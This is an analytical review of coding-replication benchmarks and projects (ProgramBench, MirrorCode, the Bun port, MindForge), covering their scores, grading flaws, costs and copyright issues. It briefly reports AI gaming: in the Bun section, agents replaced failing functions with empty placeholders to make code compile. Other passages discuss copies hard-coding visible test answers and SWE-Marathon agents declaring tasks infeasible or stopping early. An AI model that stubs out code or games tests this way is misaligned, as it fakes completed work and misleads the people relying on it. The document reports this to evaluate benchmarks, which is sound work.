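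In 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts, the agent submitted its program voluntarily rather than running out of time, but no submission passed every test. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, wrote nearly all its code in one step and, in 39.5% of its attempts, never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands. The average cost per task was $0.33 for GPT 5.4 and $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mechanize hoped replication would teach models to persist and to correct their own mistakes. These attempts suggest that leading models still lacked both habits in early 2026, at least when a simple scaffold let them decide when to stop.

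Four representative models used between 23% and 34% of their actions to run or inspect the reference program. The Claude models alternated between studying the reference program and writing code. GPT 5.4 did nearly everything in its first 30 steps, so it had little opportunity to investigate differences between its copy and the reference program.

The copies' code was quite different from the originals'. Yang and colleagues compared the code only for the 207 attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median copy had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Copies written by the four models they examined most closely had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were 1.08 to 1.62 times as long.

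The copies are shorter partly because one that passes 75% of the tests may lack features, and because a copy doesn't need code for anything the documentation leaves out. The small number of files and functions more likely reflects how models tend to write code. The tests don't penalize this, so a model trained to pass them could learn to put a whole program into one file, which may make the code harder to change later.

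### How quickly the scores rose

GPT 5.5 solved the first task within a week of the benchmark's release. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that the model solved the task at two reasoning levels, "high" and "xhigh", choosing C in one case and Python in the other. On the leaderboard that ProgramBench (2026) published on 11 May, GPT 5.5 at "xhigh" had one task out of 200 resolved and 13.5% almost resolved. By October, an unofficial mirror of the leaderboard showed 70.5% almost resolved.

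| Date in 2026 | Highest share almost resolved | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3.0% | 6 |
| 11 May | 13.5% | 27 |
| October | 70.5% | 141 |

Part of this rise may come from using more compute on each attempt. The original experiment used each developer's default settings, while GPT 5.5 ran at a very high reasoning setting. Companies may also use a different measure when they announce scores for their own models. Moonshot AI's score for K3, for example, may be an average pass rate, which can be high even when few tasks are almost resolved.

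Scores published for Claude Fable 5 may actually come from a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's protective policies caused independent tests to fall back to another model, and that this happened 100% of the time on ProgramBench.

Even with these reservations, ProgramBench scores have risen very fast. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software, OpenAI reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The share of ProgramBench tasks almost resolved rose more than that in about five months.

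The tasks can still be useful for training. A copy of a program with the median number of tests, 770, counts as almost resolved even if it fails 38 of them, so the task can still be very hard if the reward requires every test to pass. Partial credit also still works, because the group-relative formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four attempts pass 96% of the tests and four pass 98%, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with pass rates of 20% and 80%.

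But in that case only about 15 of the 770 tests separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Training teaches the model to finish the job properly if those 15 check real behaviour, but it rewards luck if they are faulty or depend on something the agent had no reasonable way to discover. Test errors that hardly mattered when models passed half the tests can therefore determine what a stronger model learns.

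The fast rise also limits the value of being able to produce tasks easily. The pipeline could make a thousand more tasks from small command-line tools, but a model that already copies such tools almost perfectly would learn little from them. Harder tasks need larger programs, which are scarcer, and judging by the coverage figures, the generated tests probably check those programs least thoroughly.

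*ChiProgramBench* (November 2026) has agents copy digital circuits instead of ordinary software. In each of its 18 tasks, the agent has to rebuild a circuit by sending signals to its input pins and observing the outputs. A circuit's response can depend on earlier signals, so the agent has to choose informative sequences of inputs. The hidden tests require the correct output at every step of the circuit's clock. The reference circuit still supplies the right answers, but its behaviour is harder to discover than that of ordinary software.

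### The dispute over fairness

Soon after the release, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the low scores were partly the benchmark's fault. The agent that writes the tests can read the source code, which is hidden from the agent that writes the copy, so the tests may cover behaviour that nobody would find by using the program normally. The post compares this to a program with a backdoor, which behaves differently when it receives one secret string. Someone who doesn't know the string could in principle find it by trying every possibility, but failing to find it isn't evidence of low skill.

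Its actual example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests use two seqtk commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention, and the agent that wrote the tests knew the commands were undocumented.

This contradicts Yang and colleagues' own audit, which reviewed all 200 tasks and reported no tests that use options or commands missing from the program's documentation. They also checked whether results might depend on accidental details of the original code, such as how it rounds decimal numbers. They found five programs where this was plausible, but no tests that depended on such details.

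If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. The researchers also argue more generally that an agent can discover any behaviour the tests check, because it can run the reference program with any input. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. An agent copying wc has a reason to try a file without a final newline, because text tools often treat such files differently, but it has no similar reason to guess the name of a command that no document mentions. A model that remembered seqtk from its training data could pass tests of such a command, so those tests would reward the kind of recall that the benchmark is meant to exclude.

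Later scores show that the benchmark as a whole isn't impossible. GPT 5.5 fully resolved one task within a week, and by October a model had almost resolved 141. But an agent can almost resolve a task even if up to 5% of its tests are unfair, while a single unfair test can keep it from fully resolving the task. The scores therefore don't show how many tasks an agent could fully resolve without luck or memory. This is a reason to be careful about training with a reward that requires every test to pass.

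One commenter on the post found a task in which the benchmark ignored 79 tests, about 10% of the total, because the reference program failed them, and took this as a sign of bad tests. The filter is meant to ignore such tests, and they don't affect the score, but they do show that the agent writing the tests made a fair number of mistakes. The filter also can't catch an unfair test that the reference program passes.

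Another commenter asked how well people would do. If skilled programmers also scored zero, we could learn little from the models' low scores about how they compare with people. Yang and colleagues can't answer this because they had no people attempt the tasks. John Yang, the lead author, has instead compared ProgramBench with SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of his in which models fix reported problems in existing code. In *Benchtalks #2* (2026), part of Snorkel AI's interview series on benchmarks, he said people had also called SWE-bench seemingly impossible when it came out. Models later did very well on it, so his comparison is a reasonable warning against reading too much into early scores, but it doesn't show that any particular ProgramBench test is fair.

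The thread also includes a proposal to grade copies with a separate language model that can read the code of both programs. A copy would pass if the model couldn't find an input on which the two behaved differently. The tests would then adapt to each copy's mistakes, and an agent couldn't pass by memorising earlier tests, even if it could see them all. This method would cost more, and its strictness would depend on how well the model searched for differences. It also wouldn't remove the unfairness the post describes, because the model could still test an undocumented command.

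### A vendor's audit

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* also concludes that the original tasks need work, identifying four kinds of problem: duplicate tests, poorly prepared environments, ways to earn a score without doing the work, and unfairness. Vetto builds such tasks and presented its audit together with 50 replacements of its own, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault.

Duplicate tests make the pass rate count the same behaviour several times. In the wc example, the program that counted lines as a reader would scored 0.8 because it passed eight similar tests on ordinary files. If one test replaced those eight and another replaced the two tests on files without a final newline, the program would score 0.5, which better reflects that it gets half of the tested behaviour wrong. But a program that always prints 0 would also score 0.5, so the score would no longer distinguish the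 two programs during training. Removing duplicates therefore makes the score more meaningful, but not always more useful for training.

Vetto wants tasks to allow for partial progress without giving most of the score for copying a program's surface features. Its procedure is much more elaborate than the original. Five leading models generate tests for each program, in up to 15 separate attempts in total, and a later stage removes redundant tests. Some agents look for defects in the task, others repair them, and others try to cheat. People choose the programs, handle ambiguous cases and make the final decision on every task.

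## MirrorCode and full-size ports: how much human work a task holds

Mechanize's argument for replication training requires long tasks, but ProgramBench gives only a guess at how long its tasks would take a person. MirrorCode is a benchmark made specifically for long coding tasks. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In each task, an agent rebuilds an entire command-line program without seeing its source code.

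### Rebuilding a program exactly

Epoch AI selected 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, compression and cryptography. As in ProgramBench, the agent works offline with the documentation and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. It also gets example tests. Because it can't see how the original is organised, it has to devise a structure for the whole program instead of translating source code piece by piece.

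The grading is stricter than ProgramBench's. The copy's normal output and error output must match the original's exactly, and a task counts as solved only if the copy passes all of its hundreds or thousands of tests. A copy that prints the right database row in the wrong format fails. So does one that words an error message differently, even if no user would care.

On average, 34% of the tests are hidden. The agent can see the rest and score its code against them while it works. Finding discrepancies is therefore a smaller part of the task than in ProgramBench, where the agent has to find them all using inputs it chooses itself. In the wc example, one visible test on a file without a final newline would reveal the problem. An agent that only stores the visible answers in a table still fails the hidden tests. A program that computes most results properly but hard-codes the answers to a few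 visible tests might pass them, if no hidden test covers the same behaviour.

Epoch AI runs the finished copy in a separate sandbox without the original, so the copy can't call the original. In one trial, Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

Models have completely rebuilt several of the 25 programs. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large ones. A model writes each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and makes three attempts at each version, for a total of 90 attempts. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. The score is the share of attempts in which the copy passes every test. Epoch AI warns against comparing these scores with those in its paper, which included the small programs, used more languages and allowed a tenth as many tokens for the small and medium programs.

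The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs that models had memorised it. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild others that showed signs of memorisation, which is the opposite of what you would expect if recall were the main cause of success. But well-known programs may be easier to remember and also harder to rebuild, so memory could help without being enough. Epoch AI therefore doesn't rule out that memorisation contributes to the results. If these tasks were used for training, a model that recalled the code would earn a reward without practising the work of rebuilding the program.

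### Estimating human time

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes a person is to time people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation does this for most of its tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve for each model. If t is the human time, the curve has the form

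P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

where a and b are fitted to the model's results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is one half, so log t = a/b. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. The model itself usually works much faster.

The human times are less certain than the formula makes them look. METR thinks they are probably too high for someone who already knows the project, because its contractors start with little context. Leaving out failed attempts, however, lowers the times. If two people finish a task in 20 and 45 hours and a third gives up after 80, the geometric mean is 30 hours and the third person doesn't count. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A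 systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Estimates of how long people need are least reliable for long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that METR has relatively few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take people. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Guesses can also be biased. In METR's original time-horizon paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were lower than the times their contractors needed.

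The estimates for large replication tasks are of this weaker kind. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 projects with expert estimates of 40 to 400 hours each, supplied by the engineers who proposed the tasks. Thirteen of the projects are clones or reproductions of existing software, such as a port of the server-management system Kubernetes to Rust and a spreadsheet modelled on Excel. Checking the estimates by timing two people on every task would take 1,600 to 16,000 hours of skilled work.

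In June 2026, the best of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold solved fewer than 30% of SWE-Marathon's tasks. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared a task infeasible or stopped too early. Mechanize hoped replication would correct all these weaknesses. Desai and colleagues criticise MirrorCode for using only one method of checking. Some of their own tasks also set speed requirements, and for some product clones another agent operates the interface to judge whether it works. Such checks can detect a slow or awkward program whose output is correct, but they make the grader harder to build than one that only compares outputs.

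*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also becoming harder to measure. METR had earlier called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its previous tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its November update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, so time horizons measured on those tasks still depend partly on estimates.

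The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is below even the shortest estimate in SWE-Marathon. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months. At that rate, horizons would grow from 12 hours to 400 hours in about 20 months, and even the longest of those projects might then be too easy to teach a leading model much. This projection assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the systems, tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that took 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

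Human hours also don't show whether a task is one long task or many short ones. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Copying a toolkit of 50 unrelated commands may be closer to 50 short tasks than to one long one. An interpreter's parts depend heavily on one another, so copying one is more likely to give an agent practice in keeping a large project consistent.

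### A C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

At first, existing test suites served as the oracle, and each agent could work on a different failing test. But when the agents tried to compile the kernel, they all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the test program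 recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Agents could then work on different faults in different files.

Carlini specified parts of the design, found the test suites and wrote new tests when he noticed the agents making mistakes. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He also came up with the most important experiment, the comparison with GCC. In ProgramBench, an agent has to design its own comparisons with the reference program, so replication training might teach agents to do some of the work that Carlini did for them.

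The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites but could not yet replace GCC. Even with every optimisation turned on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none, a weakness that correctness tests don't reveal. Its output for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, well above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it called GCC for that stage. Carlini also rated the compiler's own source code well below what an expert Rust programmer would write.

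This was looser than exact replication, because the new compiler only had to produce programs that worked, not the same machine code as GCC.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic now owns, runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. All of Bun's tests passed after 11 days. Sumner estimates the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours.

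That is about 500 times the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two figures measure different things. Sumner's agents could read the original code, and they translated its 1,448 files largely one by one, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. By METR's definition, much of the port was many short tasks. Sumner also kept correcting the process until it succeeded, whereas a time horizon describes agents working without such help.

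The port also shows why copying a program takes less work than creating it. Sumner began Bun in 2021, wrote the first version in a year and later developed it with a team. By 2026 they had already decided what Bun should do and how its parts should fit together, and a port could reuse those decisions. Mechanize measured how much practice is available partly by the effort that went into large products such as GTA V. Copying these products would probably give an agent less practice than that effort suggests, and little practice in deciding what to build.

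Sumner had two oracles: the Zig code, which let reviewing agents look for discrepancies, and Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million individual checks.

Before the agents started, Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then watched for problems and changed the agents' instructions when he found any. At one point, agents asked to make the code compile replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Before accepting the port, he read much of the new code beside the old and confirmed that the tests were running.

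The test suite still missed 19 faults that the port introduced. One came from a check that looks nearly the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside the check runs in every version of the program, but in Rust the compiler removes it from the version that users receive. That code updated a list of changed files, so automatic page reloading worked in the developers' version but broke for some users. The port also reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

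Other differences were deliberate. Sumner wanted to use Rust to prevent memory errors, and the new release fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. After 2,000 builds of a test project in a single process, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. A grader that compared only output would give no credit for the memory improvements, and would penalise any bug fix that changed what the program printed.

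The project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. At the same average price per token, a MirrorCode attempt that used its whole budget of 10 billion tokens would cost about $21,000. At the average price in Carlini's project, where cached text seems to have been a smaller share of the tokens, it would cost about $93,000. Reinforcement learning with 16 such attempts per task would cost at least $336,000 for one pass through one task. Mechanize projected $2,400 for all of a task's use in five training runs. Most attempts may need far fewer tokens, but the longest tasks could be too expensive to use often, even if they are cheap to build.

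### Rebuilding commercial games

Hobbyists have long reconstructed the source code of video games to run them on new machines, modify them or preserve them. In matching decompilation, the reconstructed code must compile to the same machine code as the original, so the game file is the oracle. This check is stricter than any behavioural test because it covers every instruction, including those that players rarely trigger.

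In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that recent models can greatly speed up the work with the right guidance, human input and code review. People therefore still directed and reviewed the better projects.

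Matching machine code doesn't show whether the reconstructed source is readable, since names and comments can change without affecting the compiled result. It also can't be used to directly check a port to another type of machine, because the compiled code has to be different. Encounter complained that people were rushing out "half-baked, barely-functional" ports while others were still reconstructing the game. Meanwhile, some people were working only to raise the percentages on the site's progress bars.

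### How artificial copying is

These projects weaken the objection that nobody needs exact copies. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, so the rewrite was worthwhile only because agents were cheap. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of Carlini's compiler. Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, expects AI to take over much manual rewriting and translation, making the design and long-term care of software matter more.

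But none of the three projects closely resembles a MirrorCode task. Sumner's agents had the source code, the game hobbyists had the machine code, and Carlini's agents could meet a looser standard than exact output. Copying a program from its behaviour alone is more like the AI cloning of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that Koebler describes, but a customer buying one of those clones probably wouldn't insist that it reproduce every quirk. The projects show that people want to preserve a program's important behaviour when they rewrite it. Exact matching trains agents to preserve behaviour, but it never requires them to decide which behaviour is important.

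### Copyright and licences

The leading European case on copying a program's behaviour is *SAS Institute v World Programming*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012. World Programming had written software to run programs made for SAS's statistical system and produce the same results. It had studied SAS's software by using it and reading the manuals, and nobody suggested that it had seen the source code. The court held that copyright in a computer program doesn't protect its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let a company monopolise ideas. It also held that a licensed user may observe and test a program to learn the principles behind it while doing things the licence permits, and that the owner can't use the licence to prevent this.

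An agent that can run a program but not read its code works in much the same way. However, the court also held that reproducing parts of a manual can infringe copyright. MirrorCode requires a copy to print the original's messages word for word, and help text can closely resemble the manual. A company that wanted to sell such a copy might have to reword the text, and the copy would then fail an exact-match test.

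Matching decompilation carries more legal risk. European law lets people decompile a program without permission only for limited purposes, such as making another program work with it, and reconstructing a whole game goes well beyond that. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, citing the games site VGC, reports that hobbyists avoid leaked material and copyrighted game assets, and that players must supply their own legally obtained copy of the game. This means the hobbyists don't distribute the artwork and sound, but it doesn't settle whether they may distribute the reconstructed code.

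In the United States, SAS lost its copyright claims against World Programming on appeal in 2023, but it had already won about $79 million for fraud, unfair trade practices and breach of its licence. A lab that trained agents to copy commercial software would therefore have to consider licence terms as well as copyright. Open-source programs pose less of a problem because their licences allow people to run and study them.

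Koebler places AI-made clones in a "copyright grey zone". Small game developers told 404 Media that people regularly steal their projects by making "clean-room" clones. Carlini also calls his compiler a clean-room implementation, because the agents had no internet access. But if the original is open source, the model may have been trained on its code. The SAS ruling doesn't settle whether the model's copy would still count as independent, because nobody suggested that World Programming had seen SAS's code.

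## MindForge: training on 562 programs, testing on other coding work

ProgramBench and MirrorCode measure how well agents copy programs, but not whether practice at copying makes an agent better at anything else. Chen, Chang and colleagues, from Huawei Canada, Queen's University and the University of Manitoba, tested this in *MINDFORGE* (July 2026). They built a pipeline that turned open-source programs into replication tasks, had a large model attempt the tasks, and then trained a much smaller model to imitate the large one's work. The small model got better at copying, and its scores also rose on seven benchmarks that were not in its training. It is hard to tell whether copying caused those gains, because imitating a stronger model can improve a weaker one on many kinds of material.

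### From 2,235 repositories to 562 programs

The researchers started with 2,235 repositories from curated lists of command-line tools on GitHub. An AI agent read each repository's source code and documentation, without running anything, and rejected programs that needed the public internet, login details or special hardware, or whose behaviour nobody could check. This left 1,206 programs. For each of these, a second agent had up to 300 steps and two hours to write a script that builds the program from source, and 1,002 programs in 15 languages passed this stage.

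The final training data covers 562 programs, 443 of them in Go or Rust. The paper doesn't explain the drop from 1,002, but two of its rules probably account for much of it. The reference program had to be native machine code containing no readable source, which is difficult for languages such as Python. The large model also had to finish an attempt within a length limit. About a quarter of the original repositories became training material. The share would probably be lower for GitHub as a whole, since the lists favour finished, self-contained tools.

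The pipeline builds each program again from the same source in a fresh sandbox, because a build can succeed once thanks to something left over on the machine. It then uses differential testing to compare the two builds, running a small set of recorded commands on both and requiring identical exit codes, standard output and standard error. This confirms that the reference program is reproducible, but the commands are too few to grade a copy, and MindForge doesn't write a large test suite for each training program as ProgramBench does.

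### Learning from a larger model

The teacher was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its developer's code page. The student, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion. The teacher worked in mini-SWE-agent, the simple scaffold from the ProgramBench experiments, and had only the reference program and its documentation. It produced 1,001 usable trajectories, averaging 177,000 tokens each. The researchers dropped 28 that were too long for the student and trained it on the other 973 for eight passes.

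Chen and colleagues kept a trajectory if the teacher marked its work finished and the result compiled. They did not check how closely the copy matched the original, because they saw no clear threshold for success. The teacher passes 64.6% of tests on ProgramBench. If the training programs were about as hard as ProgramBench's, the copies the student learned from would have failed roughly a third of similar tests.

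The reference program did help the teacher while it worked, and the teacher ran it before writing any code in 99.1% of trajectories. But MindForge did not use the program to select training data, so its training did not use the cheap automatic grader that is half of Mechanize's case for replication. ProgramGym did filter its training data with tests.

The researchers also repaired some trajectories. When a service failure interrupted the teacher, they replayed its recorded tool calls in a new container up to the last sound step and let it continue from there. They also deleted tool calls that the teacher had written in the wrong format, which often left later remarks about errors that no longer appeared in the record. GLM-5.2 rewrote those remarks to fit, and the remaining tool calls and outputs stayed unchanged.

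This removes some examples of the teacher noticing its own mistakes, a skill Mechanize hoped replication would teach. But ordinary bugs remained. A build or test failed in 736 of the trajectories, and in 627 of those the teacher edited its code within the next ten tool actions.

### Scores before and after

On ProgramBench, the student's average pass rate rose from 37.98% to 49.51%, a gain of 11.53 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 14.7). Its pass rate rose on 152 of the 200 programs and fell on 43. The trained model, MindForge-27B, almost resolved five programs. It passed every test for cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. GPT-5.5 was the only model on the official leaderboard at the time that had done the same.

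The table shows the eight other settings, starting with those most like replication. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for NL2Repo, where they are average pass rates.

| Benchmark | The agent's task | Tasks | Runs per model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Reproduce C or C++ software in Rust | 200 | 1 | 47.00 | 78.00 | 31.00 |
| NL2Repo, with tests | Rebuild a Python library from a specification | 104 | 1 | 61.27 | 71.97 | 10.70 |
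| NL2Repo, without tests | The same | 104 | 1 | 18.92 | 23.48 | 4.56 |
| FeatBench | Add a feature to existing code | 155 | 3 | 50.10 | 55.05 | 4.95 |
| DeepSWE | Carry out a long task in existing code | 113 | 1 | 1.76 | 15.92 | 14.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve a reported issue | 500 | 3 | 68.80 | 73.84 | 5.04 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolve an issue in a larger project | 731 | 3 | 45.41 | 51.34 | 5.93 |
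| SWE-bench Multilingual | Resolve an issue, in various languages | 300 | 3 | 62.55 | 67.77 | 5.22 |

The largest gain is on *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is itself a form of replication. The agent gets a description of the software's programming interface and four example cases, and must write a new version that produces exactly the same output as the original on hidden cases. In the paper's own tests with mini-SWE-agent, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 47.58% of the C-to-Rust tasks, about the same share as the student before training.

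*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) is also close to replication. It asks the agent to rebuild existing Python libraries and grades each new version with the original library's tests. The agent can't run the original and works from a written specification, which averages about 18,800 tokens. The student gained more when it had the tests than when it had only the specification. It may have learned to check its work against a source of correct answers, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

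The other five settings provide better evidence of transfer because the agent changes code it can read. Gains there were about five or six percentage points, except on DeepSWE. Tasks more similar to copying did not consistently gain more, since DeepSWE had the second-largest gain of all and NL2Repo without tests had the smallest.

All eight settings are programming tasks with fixed tests, so the results are little guide to open-ended work.

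Overlap between the training and test material can't explain the gains. Five of the 562 training repositories also appear in DeepSWE or SWE-bench Multilingual, where 17 tasks are based on them. Of those 17, the trained model solved only one that the original model had failed.

The researchers ran the longest benchmarks only once per model because of the cost, and a model can solve a task on one attempt but fail it on the next. On DeepSWE, the trained model solved 18 of the 113 tasks but failed the only two that the original model had solved. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation for 18 improvements against two losses, and even less likely for the 67 against five on RepoZero. All the gains remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the 95% interval for NL2Repo without tests starts at only 0.21 points.

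Chen and colleagues also report only one trained model. A second training run on the same trajectories might have produced somewhat different gains, and repeating the benchmarks on the same model would not measure that variation.

### Longer attempts and more edits

The trained model made about twice as many tool calls on ProgramBench as the original model and used 5.7 times as many tokens.

| Behaviour | Original student | MindForge-27B | Teacher |
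|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 174.4 | 373.0 | 186.6 |
| Tokens per task | 10.1 million | 58.2 million | not reported |
| Commands that failed | 10.98% | 9.35% | 7.15% |
| Reasoning followed at once by an edit | 27.8% | 50.1% | 61.4% |
| Response to a failure followed at once by an edit | 31.8% | 48.8% | 64.0% |
| Reference program's code lines exercised | 49.3% | 58.4% | not reported |

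The original student often found a fault and then didn't fix it. While copying Dropbear, a program for secure remote login, it noticed that its help text differed from the reference program's and named the function that needed changing. It then took another 29 actions before editing the code, 16 of which just printed the help text of an unchanged program again. When the trained model found a similar difference in another task, it changed its code in the next action, and five actions later the two help texts matched.

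Chen and colleagues argue that the trained model did not merely copy the length of the teacher's attempts, since it made twice as many tool calls as the teacher. This comparison is weak because the teacher's figures come from the training trajectories, which involve different programs and include only attempts that finished and fitted the length limit. The comparison therefore leaves out the teacher's longest attempts but includes the trained model's.

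### How much is persistence?

Part of the gain may come from working longer. In the NL2Repo-Bench experiments, scores rose steadily as the limit on interaction rounds went from 50 to 200. Some models stopped well before they had to. For example, GPT-5 averaged 78 turns and never declared its work finished on 84.5% of the tasks, often because it was waiting for a user to reply.

A fixed procedure can produce similar gains without any training. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.1 copy Python software in JavaScript, then added up to two rounds of testing and revision. The model's score rose from 26.1% to 42.9% with a basic scaffold and from 43.8% to 52.1% with mini-SWE-agent. During the extra rounds, a testing agent ran the original program to get the correct outputs, so the gain reflects both more revision and new information from that program.

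Long attempts don't guarantee good results. On NL2Repo-Bench, Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns and passed 22.7% of the tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 182 turns and passed 39.9%. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting needed only 25 tool calls per task.

Some of the evidence from MindForge also suggests that the student changed how it works, beyond putting in more effort. The rise in code coverage is not very informative, because an agent that runs twice as many commands will naturally exercise more of the reference program. But a smaller share of the student's commands failed, and it turned its reasoning into edits nearly twice as often. Continuing its old habits for longer would not obviously explain either change. These rates still don't show how much each change contributed to the score.

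A direct test would have limited the trained model to the original model's token budget, or made the original model continue past the point where it would normally stop. The paper reports neither test. It also analyses behaviour only on ProgramBench, so it is unclear whether the trained model also worked much longer on SWE-bench.

Persistence would still be useful to learn, and it was one of the five skills Mechanize expected replication to teach. But if most of the gain comes from persistence, other long tasks might teach it just as well. The extra tokens also make the trained model more expensive to use, and comparing scores alone doesn't account for that cost.

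### How much is imitation?

The student both practised copying programs and imitated a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues could have done so by training a second student to imitate GLM-5.2 on ordinary programming tasks, such as fixing reported issues, but they had no such control group. They may already have had some of the material for one, since *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier pipeline of the same name that they had applied to about 3,900 past code changes.

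The teacher was also far ahead of the student on several of the transfer benchmarks. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* lists the teacher's scores as 46.2 on DeepSWE, 48.9 on NL2Repo and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro. Training closed 32% of the gap between student and teacher on DeepSWE, 36% on SWE-bench Pro and 15% on NL2Repo without tests, compared with 43% on ProgramBench. If the skill that transferred were rebuilding whole programs, the student should have improved more on NL2Repo than on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is rough because the teacher's scores may come from different scaffolds, though FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2* confirms that the teacher also used mini-SWE-agent on DeepSWE.

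The student's more teacher-like behaviour is inconclusive, since imitation can have this effect on quite different tasks. In one experiment, *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a model on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories from simulated airline and retail tasks. The model's similarity to Claude on a measure of how tool calls depend on one another rose by 0.27, to 0.99, which is close to a perfect match.

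The form of the teacher's trajectories can matter as much as the tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained student models on different teachers' successful attempts at the same tasks of locating the code responsible for an issue. Imitating Claude or Qwen3-235B improved results on SWE-bench, but imitating o3-mini made them worse. The o3-mini trajectories often put reasoning and tool calls in separate turns, and students trained on them stopped calling tools. Joining those turns fixed the problem without changing the tasks or the teacher.

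The student may also have learned to use one particular scaffold, since mini-SWE-agent produced all the training trajectories and ran all the tests. Alibaba reports that the untrained student, using other set-ups, scored higher on four benchmarks than MindForge-27B did after training. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* lists 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 53.5 on SWE-bench Pro. A copy of the model's description, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, lists 71.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 36.2 on NL2Repo.

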